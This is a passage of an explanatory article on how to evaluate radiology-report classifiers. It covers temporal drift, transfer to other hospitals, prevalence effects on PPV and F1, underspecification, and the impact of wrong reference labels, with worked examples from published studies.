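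To isolate the effect of time, developers can train models on equal amounts of text from different years and score them on the same recent test set. Søgaard and colleagues did this with news headlines from 2004. A model trained on 1999 to 2003 scored 0.208 on a measure of word overlap with the real headlines, and one trained on 1994 to 1998 scored 0.161. Copying the article's first sentence scored 0.110, so using the older training data roughly halved the model's advantage over copying. One trivial cause was that newspapers had increasingly switched from "U.S." to "US".

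Performance declines over time at rates that vary too much between tasks for a figure from one to be applied to another. Over five years, classifiers lost as little as 1 F1 point on restaurant and shop reviews and as much as 40 on the political affiliation of Twitter users, according to *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (2021). *Time Matters* (Liu, He and Huang, 2024) also found that the decline varied across three biomedical tasks. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that language models lose more performance when trained on older text and tested on newer text than the reverse. The Turkish ultrasound classifier described earlier was tested on reports from the year before its training data, so its test may have been easier than one using reports from the year after.

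### When reporting changes suddenly

A hospital's reports can also change abruptly. *Investigating the impact of structured reporting on the linguistic standardization* found that when one radiology department replaced free text with templates, the spread of wording within each type of report fell by 27% on average between 2014 and 2019. It hardly changed between 2018 and 2019, when the templates were already in use. A classifier trained on the 2018 reports and tested on those from 2019 would have looked stable, but that result would not have shown how a classifier trained in 2014 would perform on templated reports.

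New software can have a similar effect. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance*, cite a study of intensive-care data in which the accuracy of models that predict deaths fell suddenly at the same time as a change of record system in 2008. Those models did not classify radiology reports, and the template study did not test a classifier. A hospital that has changed its templates can test the effect directly by training a classifier on reports from before the change and testing it on later ones.

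### Which splits give an estimate?

A split by date can estimate next year's accuracy if the department keeps changing at about the same pace and the test reports have their natural mix of findings. A split by radiologist can estimate accuracy for a new colleague if the held-out radiologists resemble the people the hospital hires. Similarly, a split by clinic can estimate accuracy for a new clinic in the same hospital group if the held-out clinics resemble it.

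The precision of these estimates depends on the number of radiologists, clinics or years held out, as well as the number of reports. Suppose a classifier's accuracy on five held-out radiologists is 97%, 96%, 95%, 94% and 83%. The average is 93%, but its margin of error is about 7 points, and more reports by the same five radiologists would hardly reduce it. The 83% is also worth publishing, because the classifier could do just as badly on the next radiologist's reports.

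Splits by length or vocabulary and adversarial splits are normally only stress tests, because no hospital expects all of next year's reports to be as long as its longest ones or as unusual as its most unusual ones. A score on such a split is not a worst case either. New data turned out harder than the adversarial test set on four of the seven tasks that Søgaard and colleagues studied. Stress tests are most useful for finding weaknesses. If a classifier fails on reports that contain a withheld phrase, its developers can read those reports and add similar ones to the training set. They then need fresh reports for the final test.

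## How well does accuracy carry over to other hospitals?

Testing a classifier on held-out reports from one hospital cannot show how it performs elsewhere, however those reports are split. Developers therefore also need an external test, which uses reports from a hospital or dataset that supplied no labelled training reports. Reichenpfader, Müller and Denecke reviewed 34 studies on extracting information from radiology reports and found that performance generally fell in external tests. The drop ranges from almost nothing to about 40 points, and the same classifier can do well at one new hospital and poorly at another.

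### What differs between hospitals

Hospitals differ in case mix, the range of patients and conditions they see. Suppose the invented fracture classifier finds 95% of plainly worded fractures and 70% of hedged ones. At its home hospital, 80% of the positive reports are plainly worded, so its sensitivity is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. A clinic that sees subtler injuries might hedge half of its positive reports. Sensitivity there would be 82.5%, even though the classifier is equally accurate on each kind of report at both sites.

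Writing style also differs between hospitals. Rusak, Koopman and colleagues (2023) collected limb X-ray reports from three hospitals in Queensland, Australia, for *Catching Misdiagnosed Limb Fractures in the Emergency Department Using Cross-institution Transfer Learning*. Reports averaged 52 words at an adult hospital in Brisbane and 27 words at a hospital on the Gold Coast. Headings, abbreviations and punctuation can also vary.

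Hospitals may also define the same label differently. In *Deep learning to automate the labelling of head MRI datasets*, neuroradiologists counted a prominent perivascular space (a fluid-filled gap around a blood vessel) as normal unless it was unusually large. Their classifier gave the label "abnormal" to a report that probably described such a space, and they marked this as an error. A hospital that counts all such spaces as abnormal would have marked the same answer as correct.

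### How prevalence changes positive predictive value

Prevalence also varies between hospitals, and it affects some scores even if the classifier's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. PPV depends on prevalence as follows:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = [sensitivity / (1 − specificity)] × [prevalence / (1 − prevalence)]

The hypothetical classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95.6%, so it is about 20 times as likely to flag a report with the finding as one without it. At a prevalence of 10%, the odds that a report has the finding are 1 to 9. Multiplying the two gives about 2.25 correct flags for every false one, which is a positive predictive value (PPV) of 69%. At a prevalence of 2%, the odds are 1 to 49 and the PPV drops to 29%.

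Counting reports gives the same result. Among 3,000 reports at 2% prevalence, 60 are positive, and the classifier finds 54 of them. It also flags 4.4% of the 2,940 negative reports, or about 131 false alarms. Staff would have to read more than three flagged reports to find one fracture, compared with about one and a half at the home hospital.

| Prevalence | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | PPV | F1 score |
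|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 95.4% | 92.8% | 29% | 44% |
| 10% | 95.0% | 92.8% | 69% | 78% |
| 30% | 93.9% | 92.8% | 90% | 90% |

Accuracy rises slightly at 2% prevalence, but F1 falls by 34 points. A hospital that compares its own F1 score with a published one could therefore wrongly conclude that the classifier had failed, when fractures are just rarer there. Developers can calculate these changes before collecting any external reports if they know roughly how common the finding is. But the calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and a change in case mix often alters them too.

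### Normal or abnormal at two London hospitals

Agarwal and colleagues measured how well accuracy in labelling brain MRI reports as normal or abnormal carried over between two specialist neuroscience centres in London. They fine-tuned eight published BERT-type models, with and without extra pretraining on unlabelled hospital reports, using labelled reports from King's College Hospital only. They then tested the models on 545 held-out King's reports and 283 reports from Guy's and St Thomas'. For comparison, they also tested six prompted generative models and a bag-of-words model, a simple classifier that ignores word order.

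| Model | King's | Guy's and St Thomas' | Drop in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT-type, no extra pretraining | 95.3% | 91.8% | 3.6 |
| BERT-type, pretrained on King's text | 96.8% | 94.9% | 1.8 |
| BERT-type, pretrained on both hospitals' text | 97.0% | 95.5% | 1.5 |
| Bag of words | 92.6% | 92.3% | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.0 70B, prompted | 97.1% | 94.0% | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, prompted | 96.4% | 94.2% | 2.2 |
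| Llama 3.0 8B, prompted | 93.5% | 90.0% | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 93.2% | 89.5% | 3.7 |
| Mistral v0.2, prompted | 95.6% | 90.0% | 5.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, prompted | 93.6% | 86.5% | 7.1 |

The scores are balanced accuracies. Those in the BERT-type rows are averaged over models and cross-validation folds, and the drops were calculated from unrounded scores. About 41% of the King's reports were abnormal, compared with 54% of those from Guy's and St Thomas'. That difference can't explain the drops by itself, because balanced accuracy doesn't depend on prevalence.

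Some of the drops may be due to chance, because the external test set had only about 154 abnormal and 129 normal reports. If sensitivity and specificity were similar, the 91.8% score has a margin of error of about 3 points, and the 95% interval for the 3.6-point drop runs from about 0 to 7 points. Averaging the eight models barely narrows this interval because they were all tested on the same reports. For the models pretrained on both hospitals' text, the interval for the drop runs from about −1 to 4 points.

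The bag-of-words model had the lowest score at King's. At Guy's and St Thomas' it was level with the BERT-type models that had no extra pretraining, and ahead of four of the six prompted models. A simpler model may have less capacity to learn patterns specific to one hospital. But the interval for the bag-of-words model's drop in score runs from about −4 to 4 points, so its apparent stability could also be due to chance.

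The benefit of extra pretraining is better supported because it was measured on the same external reports. Pretraining on both hospitals' text improved all eight models and raised their average at Guy's and St Thomas' by 3.8 points, or about 11 more correct reports out of 283. The gain at King's was only 1.7 points. Most of the external gain came from King's text alone. Adding text from Guy's and St Thomas' raised the average by only another 0.6 points, which may be chance. The 94.9% reached with King's text alone is the fairer estimate for a similar hospital that installs a finished model without supplying its own text.

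Reports similar to those being classified were far more useful for pretraining, per report, than general ones. Agarwal and colleagues compared their models with RadBERT, a version of the BERT-type model RoBERTa pretrained on 4.42 million American radiology reports of all kinds. They estimated that RoBERTa would need pretraining on only about 5,600 King's brain MRI reports to match RadBERT at King's, and about 12,300 to match it at Guy's and St Thomas'.

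The prompted models also did worse at the second hospital, although nobody had fine-tuned them on King's reports. One possible reason is that Agarwal and colleagues developed the prompt on King's reports. Another is that the reports from Guy's and St Thomas' were harder to classify, which would lower every model's score. Minor rephrasing of the prompt could lower Llama 3.0 70B's score by 2.3 points, not much less than the 3.1 points it lost between hospitals, so a hospital that rewrites the prompt to suit its own reports can't rely on the published score.

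An earlier comparison of the same two hospitals looks more reassuring. In *Deep learning to automate the labelling of head MRI datasets*, a BERT-type classifier had an AUROC of 0.991 at King's, which changed by only 0.001 on 500 reports from Guy's and St Thomas'. Agarwal and colleagues found that the same underlying model, BioBERT, lost 4.6 points of balanced accuracy without extra pretraining. Both results could be right. If the model's probabilities all rose or fell uniformly at the second hospital, AUROC would stay the same, but the threshold would be in the wrong place, which could lower balanced accuracy. The studies also differed in how many external reports they used and how they fine-tuned the model.

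Each study applied one set of labelling rules to both hospitals, so the results show the effect of a change in the reports but not of a change in what counts as "abnormal".

### Equal internal scores can hide different rules

Two classifiers with the same internal score can perform very differently at another hospital. In *Natural Language Processing Model for Identifying Critical Findings*, Banerjee, Davis and colleagues (2022) trained models at Emory University Hospital in Atlanta to classify reports on emergency patients as critical, acute or non-acute. They tested the models on 3,819 Emory reports and 2,039 from the Mayo Clinic. One model was the original BERT. The other, ClinicalBERT++, was further pretrained on medical text and 3 million Emory radiology reports.

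| Text given to the model | Model | F1 at Emory | F1 at Mayo |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Impression only | BERT | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Impression only | ClinicalBERT++ | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| History and impression | BERT | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| History and impression | ClinicalBERT++ | 0.96 | 0.87 |

Both models had a weighted F1 score of 0.96 at Emory when given the patient's history as well as the impression, and nothing in that score indicated that one would do far worse at Mayo. With more than 2,000 Mayo reports, a difference of 0.18 is much too large to be due to chance.

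The training reports are compatible with several different rules, a problem researchers call underspecification. An internal test can't distinguish between rules that give the same answers on reports from the hospital that supplied them. Suppose that at a trauma centre, nearly every report that begins "motor vehicle collision" describes an acute injury. One classifier might learn to recognise the injury and another might rely on the history. Both would score well at that centre, but the second would be less accurate at a hospital where fewer of those reports describe an acute injury.

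The results for BERT fit this explanation. Adding the history raised its score at Emory by 0.10 but lowered its score at Mayo by 0.24, so a team choosing the input by internal score would have picked the version that did worse at Mayo. With the history included, BERT labelled 39% of Mayo's non-acute reports as acute or critical. Critical findings at Emory were usually related to trauma, while trauma words were rare in the Mayo reports. Banerjee and colleagues describe Emory as a trauma centre and Mayo as an oncology centre.

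Errors in splitting the reports into sections could also have contributed. The program that did this used a list of headings learned from Emory reports, and the team ran the same code on Mayo's. If it misidentified Mayo's headings, the models may have received the wrong text. BERT's score on the findings section alone fell from 0.95 at Emory to 0.54 at Mayo, a drop so steep that the section-splitting is worth checking first.

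Some of the published figures also look wrong. The Mayo results for ClinicalBERT++ are the same to two decimal places in every class with and without the history, and its Emory results on the findings alone match BERT's on the impression alone, so the comparison between the two models needs confirmation. BERT's fall from 0.96 to 0.69 doesn't rely on either set of repeated figures.

Even if the figures are right, ClinicalBERT++ isn't better than BERT for every purpose. With the history included, it found 55% of Mayo's acute reports, compared with 89% for BERT, and it scored higher overall mainly because it raised far fewer false alarms. It found 54% of the critical reports and BERT found 33%, but Mayo had only 24 critical reports, and the Wilson intervals (35% to 72% and 18% to 53%) overlap.

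The best method can also differ between internal and external tests. In the comparison of 32 methods for finding follow-up recommendations, a small neural network did best on the impressions in the internal test, but Xiao and colleagues found that GPT-4 with a written prompt did best on 2,000 chest X-ray reports from MIMIC-CXR, with an F1 score of 0.969. MIMIC-CXR is public, so some of these reports may have been in GPT-4's training data.

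Developers can look for underspecification at a new hospital before anyone has labelled its reports. They take two classifiers with similar internal scores, run both on the new reports, and count how often the answers differ. When the only possible labels are "present" and "absent", exactly one classifier is wrong on each report where they disagree. If they disagree on 20% of reports, their error rates add up to at least 20%, so at least one classifier is wrong on 10% or more. Developers can conclude much less from agreement, because both classifiers may have learned the same bad rule.

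### From synthetic reports to seven Japanese hospitals

A large loss of accuracy can look harmless if PPV stays steady. *Context-Aware Sentence Classification of Radiology Reports Using Synthetic Data* (Kikuchi, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained without any real reports. GPT-4.1 wrote 3,104 Japanese radiology reports, and a smaller model labelled each sentence as background, a positive finding, a negative finding or a continuation of the previous sentence. The team fine-tuned eight models on most of these reports, then tested them on 100 others and on 280 real CT reports, 40 from each of seven hospitals. Radiologists labelled both test sets.

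Accuracy was 94% to 95% on the synthetic reports and 78% to 81% on the real ones. The PPV for positive findings fell much less. For the model that did best on the real reports, a 4-billion-weight version of Qwen3, it fell from 95.7% on the synthetic reports to 95.2% on the real ones. Kikuchi and colleagues take this stability as a sign that the models had learned the language of positive findings.

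Positive findings made up 20% of the sentences in the synthetic test set and 43% of those in the real reports. If the model performed equally well on both, its positive predictive value (PPV) should have been higher on the real reports, because positives were more common there. PPV stayed level because the model performed worse on the real reports in two ways.

| Qwen3 (4 billion weights) | Synthetic reports | Real reports |
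|---|---:|---:|
| Share of positive sentences | 20% | 43% |
| Sensitivity | 89.8% | 72.1% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| PPV | 95.7% | 95.2% |
| PPV if 20% of sentences were positive | 95.7% | 87% |

The false-alarm rates and the last row were calculated from the published figures. The model raised false alarms on nearly three times the share of sentences without positive findings, and it missed 28% of the positive findings instead of 10%. At the original prevalence, its PPV would have fallen by almost 9 percentage points.

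The real PPV still matters for the intended use, which is pairing sentences with images to train other models. Kikuchi and colleagues argue that wrong pairs do more harm than missing ones, so it may be good enough if 95% of the selected sentences are positive findings. That figure doesn't show that the model would be equally reliable on a collection with fewer positive sentences. The lower sensitivity would also be unacceptable for a hospital looking for missed fractures.

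The generative models had to answer in a fixed format, and on the real reports they also sometimes produced output that the software couldn't read. This almost never happened on the synthetic test. At one hospital, every report that caused this failure contained markers such as "[#1]", which seem to refer to attached images. The smallest Llama model gave unreadable answers for 7.5% of the real sentences, and Kikuchi and colleagues left these out when calculating its accuracy of 79.7%. Counting them as errors would lower the accuracy to about 74%. The BERT-type models didn't have this problem because they choose from a fixed list of labels.

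This was a harder change than a move between two hospitals because the training data contained no real reports. The best model's loss of about 14 points is therefore a poor estimate of what a classifier trained on real reports would lose at a new hospital.

### Classifiers that lost little

Some classifiers are nearly as accurate at other hospitals. One BERT-type model was trained on 5,040 reports from a single site to find recommendations for further imaging. Its accuracy was 99.2% on 1,260 held-out reports from that site and 99.0% on 1,260 reports from the health centre's other sites, which included community hospitals. The external reports were also more recent, from April 2022, while the training reports ended in June 2021.

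| | Training site | Other sites |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Sensitivity | 98.5% | 91.6% |
| PPV | 94.4% | 99.2% |
| F1 score | 96.4% | 95.2% |

This is a strong result, but the kind of error changed even though accuracy barely did. The percentages work out to about 2 missed recommendations out of 136 at the training site and 11 out of 131 at the others, while false alarms fell from about 8 to 1. The extra misses are probably not due to chance. A lower threshold at the other sites might catch some of them, but with a few more false alarms. For software meant to ensure that patients return for further scans, the drop in sensitivity matters more than the stable accuracy.

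In the Queensland study, Rusak and colleagues classified limb X-ray reports as abnormal (a fracture, dislocation or foreign body) or normal. They fine-tuned PubMedBERT, a BERT-type model pretrained on medical articles, on reports from two hospitals and tested it on reports from the third.

| Test hospital | Training reports | Test reports | F1, PubMedBERT | F1, older method |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
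| Gold Coast, adults and children | 1,978 | 400 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Brisbane, children | 1,880 | 498 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Brisbane, adults | 898 | 1,480 | 0.91 | 0.80 |

Rusak and colleagues cite earlier work in which support vector machines, an older method that relied on hand-picked text features, lost up to 10% to 12% in F1 when the training reports came from a different hospital. PubMedBERT did much better without any labelled reports from the test hospital. A convolutional neural network, which learns its own features, was nearly as good, with F1 scores of 0.93, 0.94 and 0.91, so the improvement isn't specific to BERT-type models.

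Scores of 0.91 to 0.94 are good, but the study gives no matching score for a model trained and tested at the same hospital, so it is unclear how much accuracy was lost in the move. The lower score for the adult hospital may also come from having fewer than half as many training reports. As in London, the labelling rules were the same for all the hospitals, which removes one source of difficulty.

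### Finding the cause of a drop

A lower external score is more useful if developers can work out what caused the drop. Suppose they test the hypothetical fracture classifier on 3,000 reports from a second hospital, 60 of them positive. It finds 48 of the 60 and raises 147 false alarms, so its PPV is 25%, compared with 69% at the original hospital.

Before interpreting the figures, the developers should read some of the text that reached the model. Missing sections, cut-off reports and unreadable answers can look like a failure to generalise, and they are usually easy to fix.

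Next they can allow for prevalence. At 2% prevalence, the classifier's original sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of 29%, so the change in prevalence accounts for 40 of the 44 lost points. The other 4 come from drops in sensitivity, from 90% to 80%, and specificity, from 95.6% to 95%.

The fall in sensitivity may come from the case mix. If half of the second hospital's positive reports are hedged, the expected sensitivity is the 82.5% calculated earlier, which accounts for 7.5 of the 10 lost points. The remaining 2.5 points could easily be due to chance, since the standard error with 60 positives is about 5 points. There is therefore no sign that the new hospital's writing style has harmed the classifier, although a larger test might reveal some harm. Developers can make the same adjustment for scan type or patient age if they have enough reports of each kind from the home hospital.

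If sensitivity falls and specificity rises at a second hospital, or the reverse, the threshold may not suit that hospital's reports. A nearly unchanged AUROC would support that explanation. The developers can then choose a new threshold using some of the hospital's labelled reports and test it on others.

The people who labelled the home reports can check whether the two hospitals define a finding differently by relabelling a sample from the second hospital without seeing the existing labels. If the classifier agrees much better with the new labels than with the existing ones, the definitions probably differ, and retraining on more reports labelled with the home hospital's definition won't help.

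Scores may also drop because the second hospital's reports are harder for any classifier. To check, developers can train a new model on that hospital's reports, using as many as they used for the original model, and test both models on the same held-out reports from that hospital. If the new model scores 94% and the original scores 88%, training elsewhere lowered the score by about 6 points. If both score 88%, the second hospital's reports are probably harder or their labels less consistent. This comparison requires many labeled reports from the second hospital, but it distinguishes harder reports from poor transfer more directly than other checks do.

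### Why one successful outside test does not cover the next hospital

An external test at one hospital samples only one hospital, however many reports it uses. The Queensland results show how much the choice of hospital can matter. Rusak and colleagues also trained a model on the 400 Gold Coast reports alone. It found 92% of the abnormal reports at the children's hospital but only 82% at the adult hospital, a difference too large to be due to chance. A team that tested it only at the children's hospital would have seriously underestimated how many injuries it could miss elsewhere.

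The seven Japanese hospitals give a rough measure of this variation. The best model's accuracy ranged from 74% to 88%, averaging 81% with a standard deviation of about 5 points. If accuracy is roughly normally distributed across hospitals, the 95% interval for the average is about 76% to 86%. The interval for accuracy at a new hospital is wider, about 68% to 94%, because it includes the differences between hospitals as well as the uncertainty about the average.

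Superficial similarity to the training reports doesn't reliably predict accuracy either. The model did best at the hospital with the shortest reports, which averaged 135 characters, although the synthetic training reports averaged about 360. At the hospital whose reports were closest to that length, accuracy was only about average. Kikuchi and colleagues suggest that disease patterns, local rules and individual radiologists' habits also matter.

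A simple calculation shows how little a few successes can prove. Suppose a hospital counts as a success if the classifier reaches some agreed standard there, and the test is large enough to tell. After successes at *k* randomly chosen hospitals out of *k* tested, the upper 95% confidence limit on the share of hospitals where the classifier would fail is

1 − 0.05^(1/*k*)

If a classifier works at every hospital in a random sample, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of hospitals where it would fail is 95% after one success, 63% after three and 35% after seven. But developers usually test at partner institutions rather than random hospitals, such as another specialist centre in the same city or another site in the same health system. Success there is good evidence that the classifier will work at similar hospitals, and weaker evidence that it will work at a small clinic with different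 patients and templates.

If developers adjust the threshold or the prompt after a poor result at the second hospital, they need reports from a third hospital for the next external test.

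## What if the reference labels are wrong?

Internal and external tests both compare a classifier's answers with reference labels. If some of those labels are wrong, the score can be too low or too high, and a larger test set won't correct it.

A label can also match the report and still be wrong about the patient. A radiologist may overlook a fracture that is visible on the scan, and a broken scaphoid may not show on the first X-ray. A report classifier's test score measures only how well its labels match the reports, so even a score of 100% would not show that the reports describe the scans correctly or that the scans reveal the patients' injuries.

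### Does the report match the scan?

*VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Nguyen et al., 2021) compared two sets of labels for 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists labelled each image by majority vote, without seeing the report or the patient's history. Another radiologist labelled the impression section of each report without seeing the image. The two sets of labels often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged between 0.31 and 0.43 across eight categories, depending on how hedged findings were counted. Agreement was highest for support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, with a kappa of 0.74.

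Many of the disagreements had causes other than misread scans. The radiologist labelling the reports had instructions to leave a general category blank when a more specific one applied. This probably explains most of the 223 X-rays that only the image panel labelled as showing an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the central part of the chest). In another 101 cases, only the panel recorded an enlarged heart. Intensive-care reports often don't mention one unless it has changed. Another 65 reports were positive for fluid around the lungs where the panel's label was negative, partly because the reporting radiologists had earlier films and wrote phrases such as "trace residual". The radiologist who reviewed the disagreements also found at least one clear error, a report that left out such fluid.

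The panel's labels can also be wrong, since a radiologist who has the patient's earlier films may correctly recognise a faint abnormality that the panel missed. Settling such cases would take other evidence, such as a later scan or an operation.

The right reference label depends on the purpose. Jain and colleagues trained a model to predict the image labels from the report text. Its F1 score against the panel's labels was 0.12 to 0.21 higher than that of the radiologist who had labelled the reports. Such a model is useful for labelling images, but a hospital auditing what its radiologists wrote would not want a classifier that adds findings they left out.

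### Where reference labels come from

The most careful way to label reports is to have several experts label each one separately, then settle their differences by vote or discussion. This takes a lot of expert time. Shetty, Goldman and Filkov (2026), in *RadAnnotate*, estimate that marking the findings and body parts in a chest X-ray report takes one to three minutes, so 50,000 reports would need 800 to 2,500 hours. Many teams rely on a single reader, whose mistakes and personal habits then go uncorrected.

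Hand-written rules label reports consistently and with little effort, but if they mislabel a phrase, they do so every time it appears. Billing codes record what a hospital charged for, which in Essen included surcharges unrelated to the report text.

Developers increasingly use language models as labellers. In *Standardizing Longitudinal Chest X-ray Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation*, Wang, Figueredo and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 500 manually annotated reports. The best results were an F1 score of 94.0% for finding sentences that compare a scan with an earlier one, and 83.8% for deciding whether the disease had improved, worsened or stayed the same. The team then had one of the models label another 95,169 reports and used those labels to compare seven report-writing systems. They caution that the labels reflect what the reports document, not clinical truth.

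Readers often can't judge the labels from what is in the published paper. *Performance of Natural Language Processing Model in Extracting Information* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 28 studies of radiology reports. Twenty of the studies did not report how well their labellers agreed, and two had no clearly defined reference standard.

### Measuring agreement between readers

Percentage agreement can look impressive when a finding is rare. Suppose two radiologists each label 60 of the 600 invented test reports "fracture present", and 48 of their choices coincide. They disagree on 24 reports and agree on 96%. But two people who each handed out 60 positive labels at random would be expected to agree on 82% (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

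κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is 0.14 / 0.18, or 0.78. If both readers had labelled half the reports positive, the same 96% agreement would give a kappa of 0.92. If each had labelled only 12 reports positive, 24 disagreements would mean that they never labelled the same report positive, and kappa would be slightly below zero.

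Because kappa depends on prevalence, a fixed scale that rates it from "poor" to "good" can mislead. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) warns against such scales for reports with several labels and more than two readers. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) recommends publishing confidence intervals and an analysis of where the readers disagree. Even perfect agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right, since both readers may follow the same unsuitable rule, such as counting healed fractures.

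### Why agreement is not a ceiling

Researchers often treat agreement between readers as the highest score a model can reach. The radiologist's F1 score on the 687 chest X-ray reports came from comparing one radiologist's labels with another's. CheXbert scored nearly the same, which Smit and colleagues took as a sign that it was close to the highest possible score.

A model can agree with a reader more often than two readers agree with each other. Suppose two readers each independently mislabel 5% of reports. If there are only two possible labels, the readers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of reports. A perfect classifier would agree with each reader on 95%.

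Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found the same effect in simulations. Two artificial readers labelled each case at random, with odds set by a single number. A model trained on 1,000 of their labels had an average F1 score of 0.67 against the readers, who scored 0.58 against each other. The model always chose the more likely label, while the readers sometimes chose the other one. Richie and colleagues also cite 20 real systems that scored higher than the agreement between their human labellers. But a model can score below that agreement if it lacks information the readers use. Scores also tended to rise with agreement in the simulations, so low agreement is still a warning sign.

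### What random label errors do to a score

Let *a* be the classifier's true accuracy and *r* the share of reference labels that are wrong. Suppose that the label errors are random and unrelated to the classifier's errors. An answer then counts as correct in two situations:

- The classifier and the label are both right, with probability *a*(1 − *r*).
- They are both wrong, with probability (1 − *a*)*r*. With only two possible labels, two wrong answers must match.

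Adding these gives

observed accuracy = *a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

With a true accuracy of 98% and 5% wrong labels, the observed accuracy is 0.931 + 0.001, or 93.2%. The formula also works in reverse:

*a* = (observed accuracy − *r*) / (1 − 2*r*)

If 3% of the labels in the invented example were wrong at random, the classifier's 95% score would imply a true accuracy of about 97.9%.

Random errors can distort other scores much more. Suppose 5% of the labels on the 600 reports are wrong, spread evenly over the 60 truly positive and 540 truly negative reports. Then 3 positive reports are labeled negative and 27 negative reports are labeled positive, so 84 reports have positive labels. A perfect classifier would flag the 60 truly positive reports, 57 of which are labeled positive. Its measured sensitivity would be 57/84, or 68%, and its measured PPV would be 57/60, or 95%, although both are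 really 100%.

Wrong labels distort comparisons between models less than they distort individual scores. If the errors are random, a difference in true accuracy is multiplied by 1 − 2*r*, where *r* is the fraction of labels that are wrong. With 5% wrong labels, a two-point lead would appear as 1.8 points on average. Errors that are not random, such as those concentrated in one group of patients, could favour one model over another.

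Label errors that are independent of the model's errors lower the expected measured accuracy of any classifier that is right more than half the time, so measured accuracy is a cautious estimate. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) similarly proves that accuracy measured against the combined labels of several people can serve as a lower bound on true accuracy. Such a bound does not generally hold when the model makes the same mistakes as the labellers.

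### When the model learns the labeller's mistakes

Suppose a labelling program reads "no change in the fracture" as "fracture absent". The mistake follows a pattern, so a classifier trained on the program's labels can learn it. Let *s* be the share of reports on which the classifier and the label are both wrong. The classifier is right and the label wrong on *r* − *s* of the reports, so both are right on *a* − (*r* − *s*). Adding the reports on which both are wrong gives

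observed accuracy = *a* − *r* + 2*s*

The table applies this to a classifier that is truly right 95% of the time, with 5% wrong labels.

| Share of the wrong labels that the classifier repeats | Observed accuracy |
|---|---:|
| 5%, as expected if the errors are independent | 90.5% |
| Half | 95% |
| All | 100% |

The score is too high whenever the classifier repeats more than half of the wrong labels. In the last row, the classifier gets one report in twenty wrong but has a perfect score.

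A random split can't reveal wrong reference labels, because the test labels contain the same kinds of mistake as the training labels. Splitting by patient, using more reports or cross-validating doesn't solve this. Even a test at a second hospital can miss the errors if the same program labels both hospitals' reports. Detecting them requires labels from an independent source.

### CheXbert and the rule-based labels

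CheXbert's development shows the problem and a partial remedy. Smit and colleagues first trained a BERT model on chest X-ray reports that CheXpert, the rule-based program, had labelled. On a random 15% of those reports held out of training, the model's F1 score was 0.977, which mainly measured how well it imitated CheXpert's rules. On the 687 reports that radiologists had labelled, its score was 0.755, barely above CheXpert's own 0.743.

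Faulty labels don't explain the whole drop, because the 687 reports came from another hospital. The score of a model trained only on radiologists' labels also fell, from 0.848 on its validation reports to 0.705. The change of hospital and labellers probably caused part of both drops.

The model trained on CheXpert's labels had learned some of the program's mistakes. Both labelled "heart size is slightly larger but still within normal range" as an enlarged heart, and "interval removal of PICC lines" as lines still in place. But where CheXpert labelled "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture" as a fracture, the model correctly labelled the fracture absent, which would count as a mistake in a test against CheXpert's labels.

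Fine-tuning the same model further on radiologists' labels raised its score on the 687 reports from 0.755 to 0.775. The final version, CheXbert, reached 0.798. It started from a BERT model with medical pretraining and was also trained on paraphrases of the hand-labelled reports, produced by translating them into German and back. CheXbert got both the heart-size and the removed-lines examples right. The rule-based labels were useful despite their errors, since the model trained on them alone had outscored the one trained only on the much smaller set of radiologists' labels.

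### Training and testing on GPT-4o's labels

The same issue arises when a language model does the labelling. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves LLM Accuracy and Reasoning in Disease Classification* (April 2026), Wei, Lin and colleagues had GPT-4o label 2,000 MIMIC-CXR reports for 13 categories and did not formally check the labels. They fine-tuned three small generative models on these labels, then trained the models further with reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers for each report, a program scores them, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. Most of the score came from agreement with GPT-4o's labels and the rest from giving reasons in the required format.

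The team tested the models on 1,000 other reports labelled by GPT-4o and on 100 labelled by a radiologist and a second expert. The two experts' labels agreed with a kappa of 0.88, and they resolved disagreements by consensus. The table gives F1 scores pooled over all categories. The expert-label scores for fine-tuning alone were calculated from the published PPV and sensitivity.

| Model | GPT-4o labels: fine-tuned | GPT-4o labels: with reinforcement learning | Expert labels: fine-tuned | Expert labels: with reinforcement learning |
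|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 0.640 | 0.707 | 0.644 | 0.729 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.809 | 0.804 | 0.783 | 0.826 |
| Phi-3 | 0.608 | 0.658 | 0.635 | 0.712 |

Reinforcement learning appeared to help all three models more when they were scored against the expert labels than against GPT-4o's. For Llama, it raised F1 by 0.043 on the expert labels but lowered it by 0.005 on GPT-4o's, so a team with only GPT-4o's labels might have dropped reinforcement learning. Wei and colleagues suggest that the benefit looked smaller on GPT-4o's labels because those labels contain the same kinds of error as the training labels. If a model stopped copying some of those errors, its score would rise only on the expert labels.

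The evidence for this explanation is weak. With 100 expert-labelled reports, the 95% interval for Llama's final score runs from 0.775 to 0.871, so the difference between the two tests could be due to chance. The reports also differed, with those labelled by experts averaging 60 words and 1.93 positive labels, compared with 48 words and 1.61 labels for the others. Five of the six scores were at least as high on the expert labels, which would be surprising if the models had copied most of GPT-4o's mistakes.

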